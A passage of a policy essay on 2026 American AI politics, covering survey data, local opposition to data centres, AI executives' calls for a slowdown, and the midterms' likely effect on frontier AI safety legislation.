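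In the summer survey, 55% of heavy users expected AI to harm children's safety online, compared with 66% of non-users. When Navigator asked people to choose their top two concerns about AI, 44% chose safety and security, which included scams, cyberattacks and AI threatening humanity. The economy and effects on society followed at 35% each. A serious security incident could therefore make AI rules a higher priority, as Snowden's disclosures did for European privacy law.

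Data centres have already had that effect in many towns. They are large and use a lot of electricity, and residents can see them, whereas almost nobody can watch a company test a model. Opposition to building one nearby rose sharply between the two Annenberg surveys.

| Oppose new data centres in their area | February–March 2026 | June–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 49% | 61% |
| Non-users of AI | 53% | 64% |
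| Light users | 48% | 60% |
| Heavy users | 48% | 60% |

Among the 1,241 adults who took part both times, opposition to data centres rose by 12.5 points, with a margin of error of less than four, so the increase was not the result of interviewing different people. Opposition grew as quickly among heavy users of AI assistants as among everyone else, even though those assistants run on data centres.

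In November, voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Mills reports that they approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. As in Austin's vote on Uber, people could decide the issue directly rather than by choosing between candidates. Most Republicans also opposed having a data centre in their area, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

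Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, told focus groups that data centres help run services such as satellite navigation and Netflix. Some participants replied that those services were "working pretty fine for me right now" and asked why anyone needed more data centres. The popularity of these services didn't help the industry here, because people were happy with what they had and saw no reason to accept a noisy building or a higher electricity bill for something better. The same attitude could lead them to accept a delay to the next AI model.

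Where customers live also matters. Airbnb's guests vote in other cities, and a data centre's customers are scattered across the country, while its neighbours all vote in the same place. If a council blocks the building, local people can still use the same AI services on their phones.

But people can oppose data centres without supporting safety rules for frontier AI. Between the two surveys, the share of people who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose only from 65% to 68%, an increase that could be chance. A politician can satisfy angry residents by stopping a building, or anxious parents by restricting companion chatbots, without requiring anyone to test a dangerous model. Limits on construction wouldn't make the models that companies train elsewhere any safer, but they might still slow AI down. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports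 that Goldman Sachs warned after the election that temporary bans could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data centre capacity.

### When company leaders ask for rules

Industries usually try to calm fears about their products. Cigarette companies spent years disputing that smoking caused cancer, and car companies blamed pedestrians. Several AI leaders have instead said their own technology is moving too fast. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call.

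These statements make it harder for a company to tell users that safety rules are unnecessary. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor quoted by Mills, said that executives' public warnings about jobs and other risks had added to people's anxiety about AI. A legislator who votes for a slowdown can also defend the vote by saying that the companies asked for one.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, offered a different explanation when Amodei published a detailed plan in November, calling it "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge resembles Stigler's theory, since large companies can afford audits and evaluators that would strain a small competitor's budget. A compulsory wait before using a stronger model to build the next one would also put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage than a voluntary one, because its rivals would have to wait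 too.

However, the main federal bills apply to developers of very large models, so most small firms would be exempt. Amodei's plan would also bind Anthropic itself, which had the top-ranked public model that month. Some of the plan's critics have interests of their own. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Andreessen Horowitz, which funds Leading the Future, invests in young AI companies that might one day have to comply. A rule can help a large company and still make the public safer, as drug approval probably does, so the plan could be good even if the charge of capture is true.

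It is also unclear how much regulation the leaders would accept. Reuters reported in October that Brockman was urging AI safeguards while the group he funds opposed regulation. Nick Penniman, head of the political reform group Issue One, summed up some leaders' message to politicians as "You can regulate us, set rules for us, but don't really". A vote in Congress on a specific bill will be a better test, because the companies will have to tell their lobbyists whether to support it.

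This split resembles the tobacco industry's division over FDA authority in 2009. A divided industry is easier to regulate because legislators hear from companies on both sides and its users don't all hear the same message.

### What the midterms changed

Observers disagree about what the 2026 midterms meant for AI. Hashim, writing the day after the vote, argued that AI hadn't decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to its clients, calls AI a "newly prominent issue" and notes that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's safety. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly credits the Democrats' victory to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Rep. Lori Trahan, who has an interest in the answer because she sponsors one of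 the main AI bills, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters backed limits on AI.

The evidence from individual races is mixed. Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Reason believes the issue mattered, but concedes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It argues that Republicans had turned against data centres too, so Democrats couldn't stand out by opposing them. That is possible, but it makes the claim that the issue mattered hard to disprove. Most likely, AI swung few votes directly and added to wider anger about prices and powerful companies, as Irwin, Hashim and Ford suggest in *Will Democrats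 splinter on AI?* (2026).

Politicians act on what they expect voters to do, so AI can affect legislation without swinging votes. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both grew more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. A campaign adviser quoted by Mills took this as a sign of public pressure, though he hadn't seen either governor's polling. Abbott lost anyway and Shapiro won. In the earlier cases, politicians backed away from rules because they feared a product's users, but these governors apparently feared voters who wanted more restrictions.

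Hashim expects strong frontier AI legislation to pass in the first months of 2027, and WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Democrats have large majorities in both chambers but would still need Republican votes. By WilmerHale's count, they had won 55 Senate seats and 256 House seats, with a few races undecided, so they would need five Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that normally end debate. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, including at least 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives. Hashim thinks the election result might persuade Trump to sign, but admits nothing about him is certain.

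Democrats may not agree among themselves either. Irwin and colleagues point out that many different kinds of Democrat won, and that their party will want policies that change how voters feel in daily life before the 2028 election. That favours action on electricity bills, jobs and children. Voters don't notice a disaster that a rule has prevented, so a legislator who has to choose may work on something more visible.

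If a safety law passes, much of its implementation will again be quiet politics. Officials will have to decide which models it covers, what counts as an adequate test and how quickly to act on a bad result, and company experts will know more about these questions than almost anyone else. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask whether staffing and leadership changes have weakened the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. Without enough staff to run the tests, that body couldn't enforce even a strict law, and few people who use AI assistants could tell that it wasn't being enforced.
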